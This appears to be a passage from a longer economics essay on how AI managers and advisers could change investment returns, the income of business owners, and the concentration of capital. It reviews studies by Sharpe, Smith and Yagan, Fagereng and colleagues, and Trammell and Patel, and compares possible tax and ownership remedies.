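Active investors, who choose which shares to hold, earn exactly the market return as a group before costs, however clever they are. Suppose all the shares in a market are worth 1,000 and return 7 percent in a year, which is 70. Passive investors, who hold every share in proportion to its value, own 400 of the 1,000 and earn 28. Active investors own the other 600 and earn the remaining 42, which is also 7 percent. After costs, active investors as a group earn less than passive investors, because research and trading cost more than holding the whole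 market.

Fund fees add up over time. If $10,000 earns 7 percent a year before fees, it grows over 30 years to about $73,200 in an exchange-traded index fund that charges 0.14 percent a year, and to about $68,000 in a mutual fund that charges 0.40 percent.

One active investor can still beat the market, but only if another falls behind it. If the market returns 7 percent and the half of active money that follows the best AI system earns 9 percent, the other half must earn 5 percent. Passive investors still earn 7 percent, although they have no AI system and may not know what the companies make.

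If every active investor had the same AI adviser, they would all put the same value on each company, and prices would move to match. Investors can profit from better information only by trading with somebody who has worse information, and nobody would. Everyone would earn 7 percent before costs. People would still hold different mixtures of shares and bonds, since a retired teacher can't afford the same losses as a young surgeon, but nobody would earn extra for picking shares well.

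In listed shares, AI traders can't out-earn people who hold the whole market, because the traders' gains come from other traders. This weakens Mowshowitz's argument that AI systems will out-earn people and end up with all the capital. The AI systems would have to earn more somewhere else, such as in new companies that they keep private.

Sharpe's proof also has a gap that could lose passive investors money. In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen (2018) objects that Sharpe assumed a market portfolio that never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and the lists that index funds follow change, so even passive investors have to trade, and active managers as a group can earn positive fees. As an invented example, suppose that each year companies issue new shares equal to 2 percent of the market, at prices 10 percent above what the shares are worth.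 Holders of the market would lose about 0.2 percent of their money a year, or nearly a tenth over 50 years. AI managers who knew far more about their companies than any outsider might be able to sell shares at a bigger markup.

In Pedersen's account, active managers do useful work for their fees because they help direct money to the companies that can use it best. This work would still be needed if all advisers were identical, but the fee would probably be small, since any saver could run a copy of the adviser.

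### What happens when the owner dies

Many of the highest-paid Americans own and run a business, and it isn't obvious whether their income comes from owning it or running it. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) examines this using tax records that link 11 million firms to their owners.

The firms are "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax themselves because the owners pay tax on their shares of the profit. In 2014 more than 69 percent of the top 1 percent of American earners had some pass-through income. A typical firm owned by somebody in the top 0.1 percent is a regional business, such as a car dealer or a drinks distributor, with $20 million in sales and 100 employees. Lower in the top 1 percent, the owners are more often doctors, dentists, lawyers and consultants.

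Smith and colleagues looked at 765 firms where an owner under 65, who had earned more than $1 million the year before, died between 2005 and 2010. They compared each firm with others in the same industry that had similar sales and an owner of similar age and income who hadn't died. Profits in the two groups had moved together until the death. Four years after it, yearly profit for each worker the firm used to have was $20,591 lower than it would otherwise have been, when similar firms were making $38,401. The owners who died had held 65.7 percent of their firms on average, so the researchers scaled the loss up to a full owner:

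20,591 / (38,401 × 0.657) = 0.816.

In other words, losing an owner completely would cut profit by about 82 percent. The deaths of majority owners did nearly twice as much damage as those of minority owners. The effect was close to zero when the owner was 75 or older, and so less likely to be running the business.

An unexpected death can disrupt any firm, so Smith and colleagues repeated the exercise with 5,312 firms whose owners seemed to have retired. They assumed a retirement when a firm paid wages to at least one owner for four straight years and then paid none to any owner for two. The fall was 83 percent. Four years later, 13 percent of the firms were paying wages to an owner again, so some of these owners hadn't retired and the true effect may be larger.

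The four-fifths fall in profit overstates how much worse firms became when their owners left. Owners of pass-through businesses have a tax reason to take their pay as profit. When an owner leaves, the firm pays a manager a salary instead, so its profit falls even if the manager is just as good. Pay also moved from wages to profit when firms switched to pass-through status. In the year of the switch, their wage bills fell by 2.3 percent of sales and their profits rose by 1.7 percent. Earlier studies had found differences of only 10 to 25 percent in profitability, but they compared one chief executive with another, while Smith and colleagues measured everything the owner contributes.

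### How much of top incomes is ownership

Across several income groups, Smith and colleagues attributed three-quarters of pass-through profit to the owner's human capital, meaning whatever the firm loses when the owner leaves, and the remaining quarter to the property. With that split, 53 percent of the income of the richest 1 percent of Americans in 2014 came from work and ability, and 47 percent came from ownership. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman had earlier estimated the share from work at only 45 percent, mainly because they counted all the profit of one common type of pass-through firm as a return on capital.

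Ownership provides a larger share of income at higher incomes. In the top 0.1 percent, only 42 percent of income came from work and ability. Yet 56 percent of the people earned most of their income that way, so the largest incomes in the group depended most on ownership.

Human capital, as measured here, includes more than productive ability: it also covers an owner's contacts and reputation, and a talent for extracting money from others without producing anything. If a builder wins contracts because he went to school with the mayor, that advantage would end with his death, so the method would credit it to his human capital.

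### Why some fortunes grow faster

People who don't run a business also earn very different returns, and part of the difference lasts. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) follows everyone in Norway from 2004 to 2015, using the reports of what people own that Norway requires for its wealth tax. After inflation, wealth returned 3.8 percent a year on average, weighted by wealth. People at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points more than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax. Debt probably explains much of that gap, because Norwegians who owed more than they owned had negative returns on average.

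Fagereng and colleagues found that people's wealth, age and education, along with the assets they held and how risky those were, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a fixed advantage or disadvantage for each person over the whole period raised the share explained to a half. The rest was mostly good and bad years that didn't repeat.

The size of the lasting advantage depended on what people owned:

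| Type of wealth or debt | Typical spread of the lasting differences between people (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Shares, bonds, deposits and other financial wealth | 1.3 percentage points |
| Cost of debt | 2.0 points |
| Housing | 5.2 points |
| Private businesses | 50.3 points |

The pattern fits Sharpe's arithmetic. Investors in financial assets can't do much better than one another for long, but owners of private businesses can, and a manager's talent can matter most there. Some of the business owners' returns may be pay for their work, as in the American firms. The housing figure is less reliable because it relies on returns estimated from each home's characteristics.

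It looks like an AI adviser could remove some of the smaller differences. Norwegians with a university degree in economics or finance borrowed at rates about half a percentage point lower than people who had stopped at high school, probably because they knew where to find cheaper loans. On a $300,000 mortgage, that is $1,500 a year. Even on bank deposits that the state fully insured, some people regularly earned more than others. If everyone had a good adviser, people without the education would get these gains too, and banks would lose what they now make from customers who don't shop around.

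In Sweden, the higher returns of wealthy households have less to do with talent. Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, found that a household's expected return rose with its wealth and depended mainly on how much market-wide risk it took. Equitable Growth's *Risk, return, and skill in the portfolios of the [Swedish] wealthy*, a summary of an earlier version, reports that the share of risky assets was 21 percent for the median household and 95 percent for the top 0.01 percent. If safe assets returned 1 percent and risky ones 6, the median household would earn about 2 percent and a household in the top 0.01 percent nearly 6, even with equal skill.

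The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Bach and colleagues estimated what each portfolio should earn given its risk, which leaves little room for skill to show up, while Fagereng and colleagues measured what people actually earned. Fagereng's team agrees that risk matters a great deal, but they don't think it explains all of the lasting differences in returns. They note that the differences are largest in private businesses, where ability should count most.

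An AI adviser could tell the median Swedish household to hold more shares, and for many households that would be good advice. But a family that may need its savings for a new boiler next winter can't wait out a crash as a very rich one can, so some of the gap would remain however good the advice.

Owners can also pass their capital to their children far more reliably than their talent for using it. In Norway, if one parent's lasting return was 10 points higher than another's, the first parent's child had a lasting return only about 1.3 points higher on average.

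### Luck

Much of what looks like skill among the richest households is chance. Bach and colleagues found that gains and losses specific to one household's investments didn't persist from year to year, but still led to large differences in the richest households' long-run returns. Some of these households did well because they happened to own the right company.

Owners are entitled to gains that come from luck. If the price of oil doubles, an oil company's shareholders profit without having done anything. Hired managers have a weaker claim to such gains, but they also get a share. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2001 that American chief executives' pay rose about as much when profits rose for reasons outside their control as when profits rose in general. Better-governed companies paid their chief executives less for such luck.

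An AI manager with a fixed fee would leave the whole windfall with the shareholders. If its supplier wants a bonus tied to profit, the owners would have an easier way to separate luck from effort. When every oil company has the same AI manager, a rise in profit across all of them is probably luck, and the owners can subtract it before calculating the bonus. This fails if the managers all slack in the same way.

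### Owners who manage and owners who don't

Suppose two car dealerships of the same size, in similar towns, each make 100 a year before anyone is paid to manage them. One owner manages her dealership herself and keeps the 100. The other pays a manager 75 and keeps 25, the three-to-one split that Smith and colleagues estimated. Then a supplier offers an equally good AI manager for 5.

| | Owner who used to manage | Owner who used to hire a manager |
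|---|---|---|
| Before AI managers | 100 | 25 |
| Both use AI managers, prices unchanged | 95 | 95 |
| Competition has passed the saving on to car buyers | 25 | 25 |

At first both owners are better off. But management no longer limits the number of dealerships, so new ones open and prices fall until a dealership makes 30 before the fee. Both owners are then left with 25, the return on the site, the stock and the brand. The passive owner has lost nothing, while the owner who used to manage has lost three-quarters of her income. If she did the job herself, she would earn only 5 more a year. She could take another job, though AI systems might have lowered the pay for that too.

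If the law limited each town to one dealer, prices wouldn't need to fall, and both owners might keep close to 95. The passive owner would then be far better off without being any more able.

The example overstates how much an AI manager would take away. A dentist who owns her practice earns much of her three-quarters by treating teeth, and an AI system that only managed the practice would leave her that. Contacts and reputation are also hard to copy, so a builder who knows the mayor would keep winning contracts. But many people are exposed. Smith and colleagues counted more than 1.1 million pass-through owners in the top 1 percent in 2014, far more than the number of executives at listed companies, whose pay gets most of the attention.

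An owner who expected this might sell. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* models founders who sell their firms to outside investors even though they remain important to the firm for a long time. They sell because a founder can gain from both the sale price and the job she keeps afterwards, while an outsider gains only by owning. An AI manager as good as the founder would remove her gain from the job. Selling would then help her only if the buyers expected less from AI managers than she did.

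The furniture family is somewhere between the two dealers, since it owns 40 percent of the shares and also receives the daughter's salary. If she earns more there than she could elsewhere, the difference is part of the 8 that control is worth to the family. Rivals with AI managers would cut prices, leaving the company less money to pay her. That part of the 8 would then shrink even if the family never delegated, and the family would have less reason to hold out.

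## Who gains when ownership is concentrated

As AI managers take over running firms, more of what firms earn will go to people for owning them, and some people own vastly more than others. At the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the richest owners would keep pulling further ahead as this happens. The economist Thomas Piketty had made a similar prediction in 2013 without relying on AI. Trammell and Patel think his account of the past was wrong but that automation will make his prediction come true.

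### Why growing fortunes used to correct themselves

Piketty observed that rich people save more than others and earn higher returns, so capital collects in fewer hands. Trammell and Patel accept this but point out that it makes incomes more unequal only if capital keeps earning a large part of national income as it accumulates.

They imagine a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can sell more water by digging another well. But if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that the owners together earn less than they did at the start, and everyone else gets water for almost nothing. Machines have worked in much the same way, because each one needed a worker to use it and a worker can use only so many. As the rich built up capital, its return fell and wages rose.

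The strength of this effect depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. More capital per worker raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, when capital and labour are called *gross substitutes*, and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1, when they are called *gross complements*. The table shows a textbook economy with a fixed number of workers, in which capital starts with 40 percent of income.

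| Capital, compared with the start | Capital share if the elasticity is 0.5 | Capital share if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 2 times | 25 percent | 49 percent |
| 10 times | 6 percent | 68 percent |
| 100 times | under 1 percent | 87 percent |

With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the capital cuts its owners' total income by 22 percent and raises wages by 56 percent.

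Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1 in past economies. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust for the United States. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour was scarcer. The American capital share has risen recently, to as much as 44 percent in one measure, but that may have little to do with machines replacing workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research by Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise to housing and firms' markups.

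Trammell and Patel expect full automation, by which they mean plentiful machines that could make every good and service or a close substitute for it, to push the elasticity above 1. People might still work, and might even be paid very well. But robots that don't need human workers stay useful as they multiply, so their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 percent. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when this will happen.

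### An unequal start

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything. It equals half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average amount. If a tenth of the people shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9.

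Trammell and Patel give an American Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, full automation would therefore raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But people own different mixtures of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and the poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own home. A cheap house doesn't help build robots or data centres, and the land under it may not either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Shares would gain more from automation, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares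 above 0.9.

### Eight percent against five

A modest difference in returns can turn a large gap into an enormous one. Suppose one owner has $10 million and earns 8 percent a year, another has $1 million and earns 5 percent, and both reinvest everything. After t years, the first owner has

10 × (1.08 / 1.05)ᵗ

times as much as the second. After 50 years, they have about $469 million and $11.5 million, a ratio of 41 to 1. After a century, it is 167 to 1. The poorer owner has become much richer, but owns a shrinking part of the economy.

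An owner who insists on running her own firm could be in the second position. If she earns 5 percent a year and an AI manager would have earned her 8, after 50 years she has about a quarter of what she could have had.

Equally good AI advisers would even out returns on listed stocks, and Trammell and Patel expect investing genius to stop mattering eventually. But rich investors could still buy into private firms that small savers can't reach. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time of their essay. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in its technology, which is hard for outsiders to assess. Large investors can pay for a proper investigation that small savers can't afford.

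Concentration could also reinforce itself. Firms accept the cost of a stock-market listing to raise money from the public. If a few people had nearly all the money, firms would have little reason to list. But AI might make private firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool many small savings. Trammell and Patel expect the gap in returns to shrink or grow depending on which effect is stronger, but they doubt it will vanish.

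People who saved the most would pull ahead even if everyone earned equal returns. People who took the right amount of risk would also pull ahead. Suppose an investment doubles in half of all years and loses 60 percent in the others, for an average gain of 20 percent. After one good year and one bad one, someone who invests everything has 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times what they started with. Someone who invests a third of their money each year and keeps the rest in cash has 1.33 × 0.8 = 1.07 times what they started with. The Kelly rule is the formula that gives this fraction of a third. Trammell and Patel say that if people save at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who follow something like the Kelly rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

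Heirs have traditionally broken up fortunes by spending them. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to use more trusts that pay out income but don't let descendants touch the capital, and they note that it may be easier to commit an AI agent to a policy than to commit a person to one. A founder could therefore leave her furniture company to an AI trustee that her grandchildren had no power to dismiss. They would have a claim on the profits, but she would have permanently decided on their behalf to delegate control.

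### Why entrepreneurs would stop breaking up old fortunes

New companies have also threatened old money. Small firms that grow very fast take customers from established ones, and a large part of the gain goes to the new firms' founders and early employees. A person without an inheritance can become richer than the heirs, whether or not those heirs invested in the business.

Suppose a start-up becomes worth $1 billion, with its founder and early staff owning half and its investors the other half. If an AI system founds and staffs the next one, the investors can own all of it and pay a fee for the system. The new fortune then belongs to people who already had money. In Trammell and Patel's account, this ends the "churn" of wealth. Millidge expects owners of old capital to lose ground to new kinds of capital. They disagree about who would own what the AI entrepreneur creates. If investors own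 it, established fortunes grow, but if AI systems or their makers do, those fortunes can lose ground as quickly as Millidge fears.

Rudolf Laine makes a broader case for entrenchment in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He starts by arguing that money has been hard to turn into results. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and beat it despite having less money for most of its history. Laine blames the difficulty of hiring, since rich people often can't tell who is talented, few people are, and the best of them tend to care about something besides money.

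AI removes most of these obstacles. Once someone has found an AI that is an outstanding researcher, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and have it work on whatever they want. An investment fund might start hundreds of companies without having to find any human founders. Laine expects that people without money or connections will no longer be able to build careers by outcompeting those who have both, though politics would be the least affected. How much people mattered would then depend on what they or their parents owned when AI replaced labour.

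Laine doubts that politics would undo this. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, violent revolution, state collapse, and pandemics. The taxes that shrank the British peers' fortunes after the First World War roughly fit this pattern.

It is less clear that today's rich would be the ones entrenched. Cheap talent would shift profit to the owners of whatever is still scarce, perhaps electricity, sites or permission to build, and those owners may not be today's rich. Rich investors would also compete with one another, and if they can all run the same AI founder, it gives none of them an advantage. Laine's argument is stronger when applied to people with no capital, because they would have nothing scarce to sell.

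Countries face the same problem. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they could import equipment and put underused workers to better use. If equipment no longer needs workers, poor countries lose this way of catching up. Trammell and Patel argue that oil and minerals would not make up for the loss, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

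### When few people own the AI suppliers

The owners of AI suppliers could gain more than anyone. In the running example, a lone supplier could charge a sole owner almost $12 million to manage the furniture company. Suppose it charges $11 million, spends $1 million running the system, and does the same at 1,000 similar companies. Each family becomes $9 million richer and gives up control that it valued at $8 million. The supplier makes $10 billion. If ten people own it, they gain $1 billion each.

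A rival with a slightly worse system would cut the fee to 3. Each family would then gain $17 million, and the supplier would make $2 billion. Wider ownership of the supplier would also spread the money, because a listed supplier's profit would reach millions of people through index funds. But 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, so many people would still be left out.

History gives some reason to doubt that suppliers will keep most of the profit. Trammell and Patel note that the gains from a new technology have mostly gone to the owners of whatever is useful alongside it. Most of the gains from railways went to people who traded the goods that trains carried, rather than to the railways' engineers and owners. The equivalent for AI managers would be the owners of well-known brands and good sites. Technology developers still tend to do better than the average firm, though, and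 an AI supplier could serve customers all over the world at once, which a railway couldn't.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models who gains from automation when households differ in wealth and skill. In the model, automation creates rents, and households' returns depend on how much of those rents goes to domestic owners of assets. A household that loses wages can still gain overall if it owns enough of the firms that collect the rents. The worst scenario combines heavy automation of low-skilled work, machines that soon become obsolete, poor chances of retraining, and concentrated ownership.

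*Uneven Growth*, by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, finds that automation increases inequality by raising the return on wealth. The more this return rises, the less of the gain from automation reaches wages, so incomes at the bottom can stagnate while the economy grows. A family with no capital would then do badly whether the rents went to AI suppliers or to the firms that used AI.

### How far machines would replace labour

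Brian Albrecht replied to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share for some time, but objects that a rising share is very different from one that reaches 100 percent. For that to happen, he argues, either people would have to be worthless at every task or the capital stock would have to grow forever.

Capital keeps growing only while the next machine earns enough to cover the value it loses each year plus the return savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent. Fast progress makes this harder because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year, a figure Trammell and Patel cite for AI chips, and savers want 3 percent, the next machine has to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist.

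In the textbook economy above, with an elasticity of 2, the next unit of capital earns

0.16 + 0.24 / √K,

where K is the amount of capital compared with the start. The return falls from 40 percent towards 16 percent and never goes below that. The outcome then depends on how fast machines lose value.

| Value lost each year | Return savers need before that loss | Capital when growth stops | Final capital share |
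|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 33 percent | 2 times the start | 48 percent |
| 15 percent | 18 percent | 144 times | 89 percent |
| 10 percent | 13 percent | never stops | approaches 100 percent |

These figures are illustrative, and a different floor for the return would change all of them. They support Albrecht's claim that easy substitution isn't enough to raise the capital share to 100 percent. Mowshowitz thinks that claim misses the point, because Trammell and Patel are asking what happens after machines have replaced labour completely.

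Whether capital receives 89 or 100 percent of income hardly matters for inequality, since income would be nearly as concentrated as wealth in both cases, but it matters a great deal to people who live on wages. In the middle row, wages rise to 5.4 times their starting level, even though workers receive only 11 percent of income.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that without a steep, worldwide tax on capital or its income, inequality will become extreme. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as they earned wages. If savers require a 3 percent return after tax, and the government takes half of the return left after depreciation, capital has to earn 6 percent after depreciation and before tax. People save less until it does, so firms have fewer machines per worker and wages fall.

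In the middle row of the table, this tax would cut final capital from 144 times its starting level to 23 times. Wages would end at 2.5 times their starting level instead of 5.4. Even if workers also received all the tax revenue, they would get the equivalent of 3.7 times their starting wage, still less than without the tax. Albrecht also points out that a tax has this effect because capital can expand and move so easily, which Trammell and Patel's account of inequality requires.

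His result depends on savers who stop saving when the return drops below what they want. Someone with more money than she can spend might save the same amount at a 1 percent return as at 3 percent, and then the tax would fall mostly on her. Workers also have less to lose from the tax as machines replace them. Once wages are close to zero, almost any tax that pays for transfers would leave people without capital better off.

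Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would slow growth more than a similar tax does today, because growth would come from accumulating capital. Countries would also need to cooperate. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, she will put all her new investment in the other. She needs around a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one if capital earns 5 percent, but less than a year if it earns 100 percent. Albrecht adds that a worldwide agreement would prevent this shift but couldn't stop people from spending their money instead of saving it.

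A tax on profits could also change who runs firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers and finds that a proportional profit tax has no effect on how much they automate, because a company that keeps half its profits still prefers a plan that earns 15 to one that earns 10. Such a tax can affect the choice of an AI manager, because it doesn't reduce the private benefits of control. A sole owner of the furniture company gains 15 by delegating and gives up control worth 8. If the government takes half the gain, the owner would get only 7.5 by delegating, and so keeps the daughter in her job. A tax meant to share out the profits from AI managers would therefore lead some owners not to hire them.

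### Whether to measure wealth or consumption

Tom Holden, whose objection Mowshowitz reports, thinks inequality matters in consumption but not in wealth. An owner with $1 billion who spends $200,000 a year and reinvests the rest lives no better than a surgeon who spends the same. Taxing the owner's capital would reduce investment, so Holden would tax what people spend.

A post at Econlib (2015) explains why a consumption tax still reaches the rich. Wealth is the present value of everything its owner, her heirs and the people she gives to will ever consume. If half of that spending goes to tax, the government has in effect taken half the wealth once. Waiting to spend doesn't change the present value of the tax. A 50 percent tax on capital income is much harsher on patient savers. It cuts an 8 percent return to 4 percent, and after 50 years the saver has about 85 percent less than she would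 have had without the tax.

Trammell and Patel have since accepted part of this argument. In a note they added in January 2026, they say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would cause no inefficiency in an economy where output grows in proportion to capital. But it would not stop the richest from eventually owning all the capital. They want to spread ownership itself, because they think owning capital gives people real power over production.

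Mowshowitz doesn't see inequality as the main problem. He would be delighted to have a thousand times what he has now, and a life without ageing, while somebody else owned a galaxy. He thinks a very small tax would support everyone in such a rich world, provided that people could still control the government that collected it. He takes seriously the objection that people with enough wealth can turn it into political power. He quotes the start-up investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires didn't do this but no longer feels able to say so.

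Power over firms is part of the same objection. The billionaire who lives like a surgeon may control dozens of companies, choose the AI managers at all of them, and set those managers' goals. Consumption figures would show none of this. Mowshowitz also notes that AI systems don't consume the way people do. If an AI manager kept some of the profit and reinvested it, a consumption tax wouldn't apply to that money.

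### Comparing the remedies

We can test different policies on the owners with returns of 8 and 5 percent. Without any policy, the ratio of their wealth grows from 10:1 to 41:1 in 50 years. The table excludes the effects of how the government uses the money.

| Policy | Gap in wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 41 to 1 |
| 50 percent tax on all consumption | 41 to 1 |
| Tax of 2 percent of wealth a year on both owners | 41 to 1 |
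| 40 percent inheritance tax on the larger fortune, paid once | 25 to 1 |
| 50 percent tax on both owners' capital income | 21 to 1 |
| Tax of 2.8 percent of wealth a year on the larger fortune only | 10 to 1 |
| Both owners can earn 8 percent | 10 to 1 |

The taxes that take the same proportion of both fortunes don't change the relative gap between them, although paying the proceeds out equally to everyone would narrow it. The tax on capital income narrows the gap because it takes more from the owner with the higher return, but it leaves the larger fortune at $71 million instead of $469 million. In the real economy, some of that difference would be investment that never happened, such as new factories.

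*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a constant consumption tax reduces income inequality when it pays for a basic income, though by less than taxes aimed at capital and AI. It finds the opposite if the money goes to capital investment or AI subsidies. A consumption tax with higher rates for big spenders would reduce inequality more, but Trammell and Patel warn that rich people could delay spending until a later government cut the rates. In the United States, a value-added tax would also clearly avoid the constitutional limits that might stop a wealth tax. Brian Galle, a law professor, nonetheless argues in *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) that consumption taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory answer to inequality.

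*Inheritance taxes* should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But in the example, a single tax at death would have to be about 76 percent to undo 50 years of faster growth and bring the gap back to 10 to 1. Mowshowitz expects medicine to improve so much that the richest people may not die at all.

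*Taxes on land and other natural resources* have the advantage that nobody can move the land or stop producing it. But they can't raise more than the resources earn. If a field earns its owner 50 a year, nobody will want to own it at a tax of 60. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of income, so Trammell and Patel think this tax is worth having but too small to limit inequality.

They also suggest a spending requirement, like the rule that makes American foundations pay out 5 percent of their assets each year. It would stop the most patient savers from outgrowing everybody else. Mowshowitz objects that spending would be hard to define and that the rule would encourage colossal waste.

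*Wider access to private firms* directly addresses the difference in returns. Trammell and Patel suggest letting some banks invest savers' deposits more freely, loosening the rules for listed companies, or taxing private firms more heavily. If small savers could earn 8 percent too, the gap in the example would stay at 10 to 1 without any tax. This would not help people without savings, and banks that took more risk with deposits would need stronger government insurance.

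### Who would control the shared capital

Wider access could spread the profits while leaving control with a few. In their January note, Trammell and Patel argue that if large investors earn more, it is efficient for them to manage everyone's capital. Suppose the owner with $1 million hands it to the owner who can earn 8 percent, and gets 7 percent in return. After 50 years she has $29 million instead of the $11.5 million she would have had on her own, and the large investor has collected a fee. Without obstacles such as the difficulty of enforcing the promise, everyone with a small fortune would gain by doing this, but they would then have as little say as other dispersed shareholders.

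Governments could pool the capital instead. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing income from automated production by how much control they give citizens. A *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, leaves the firms with their existing owners. With a *sovereign wealth fund*, the government owns shares and can distribute the dividends. The fund can vote on who runs a company even if the company moves abroad. With *universal basic capital*, the government gives people shares of their own. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys proposals, including a tax that would give the public a stake in AI firms. That stake could go into a sovereign wealth fund.

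Trammell and Ho rank universal basic capital above the fund for giving citizens control, but they note that a democratic government that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than scattered shares would. That seems likely for decisions about dismissing an AI manager. A citizen with a few shares in each of a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them, while a fund with 30 percent of the votes can afford to hire people who do. But whoever ran the government would also be tempted to use the fund for their own ends.

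Trammell and Ho acknowledge that some people would prefer cash to shares, and anyone who wanted shares could buy them with a basic income. They also point out that rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly, so such payments needn't stop when wages do. The case for handing out ownership is stronger if people would save too little to protect themselves, or if concentrated control of automated factories would threaten everyone else.

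The most extreme arrangement Trammell and Ho describe would give each citizen some equipment and a device that could direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop production as strikers do now, without having to win a shareholder vote, but a quarrel between neighbours could also close a power station. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.
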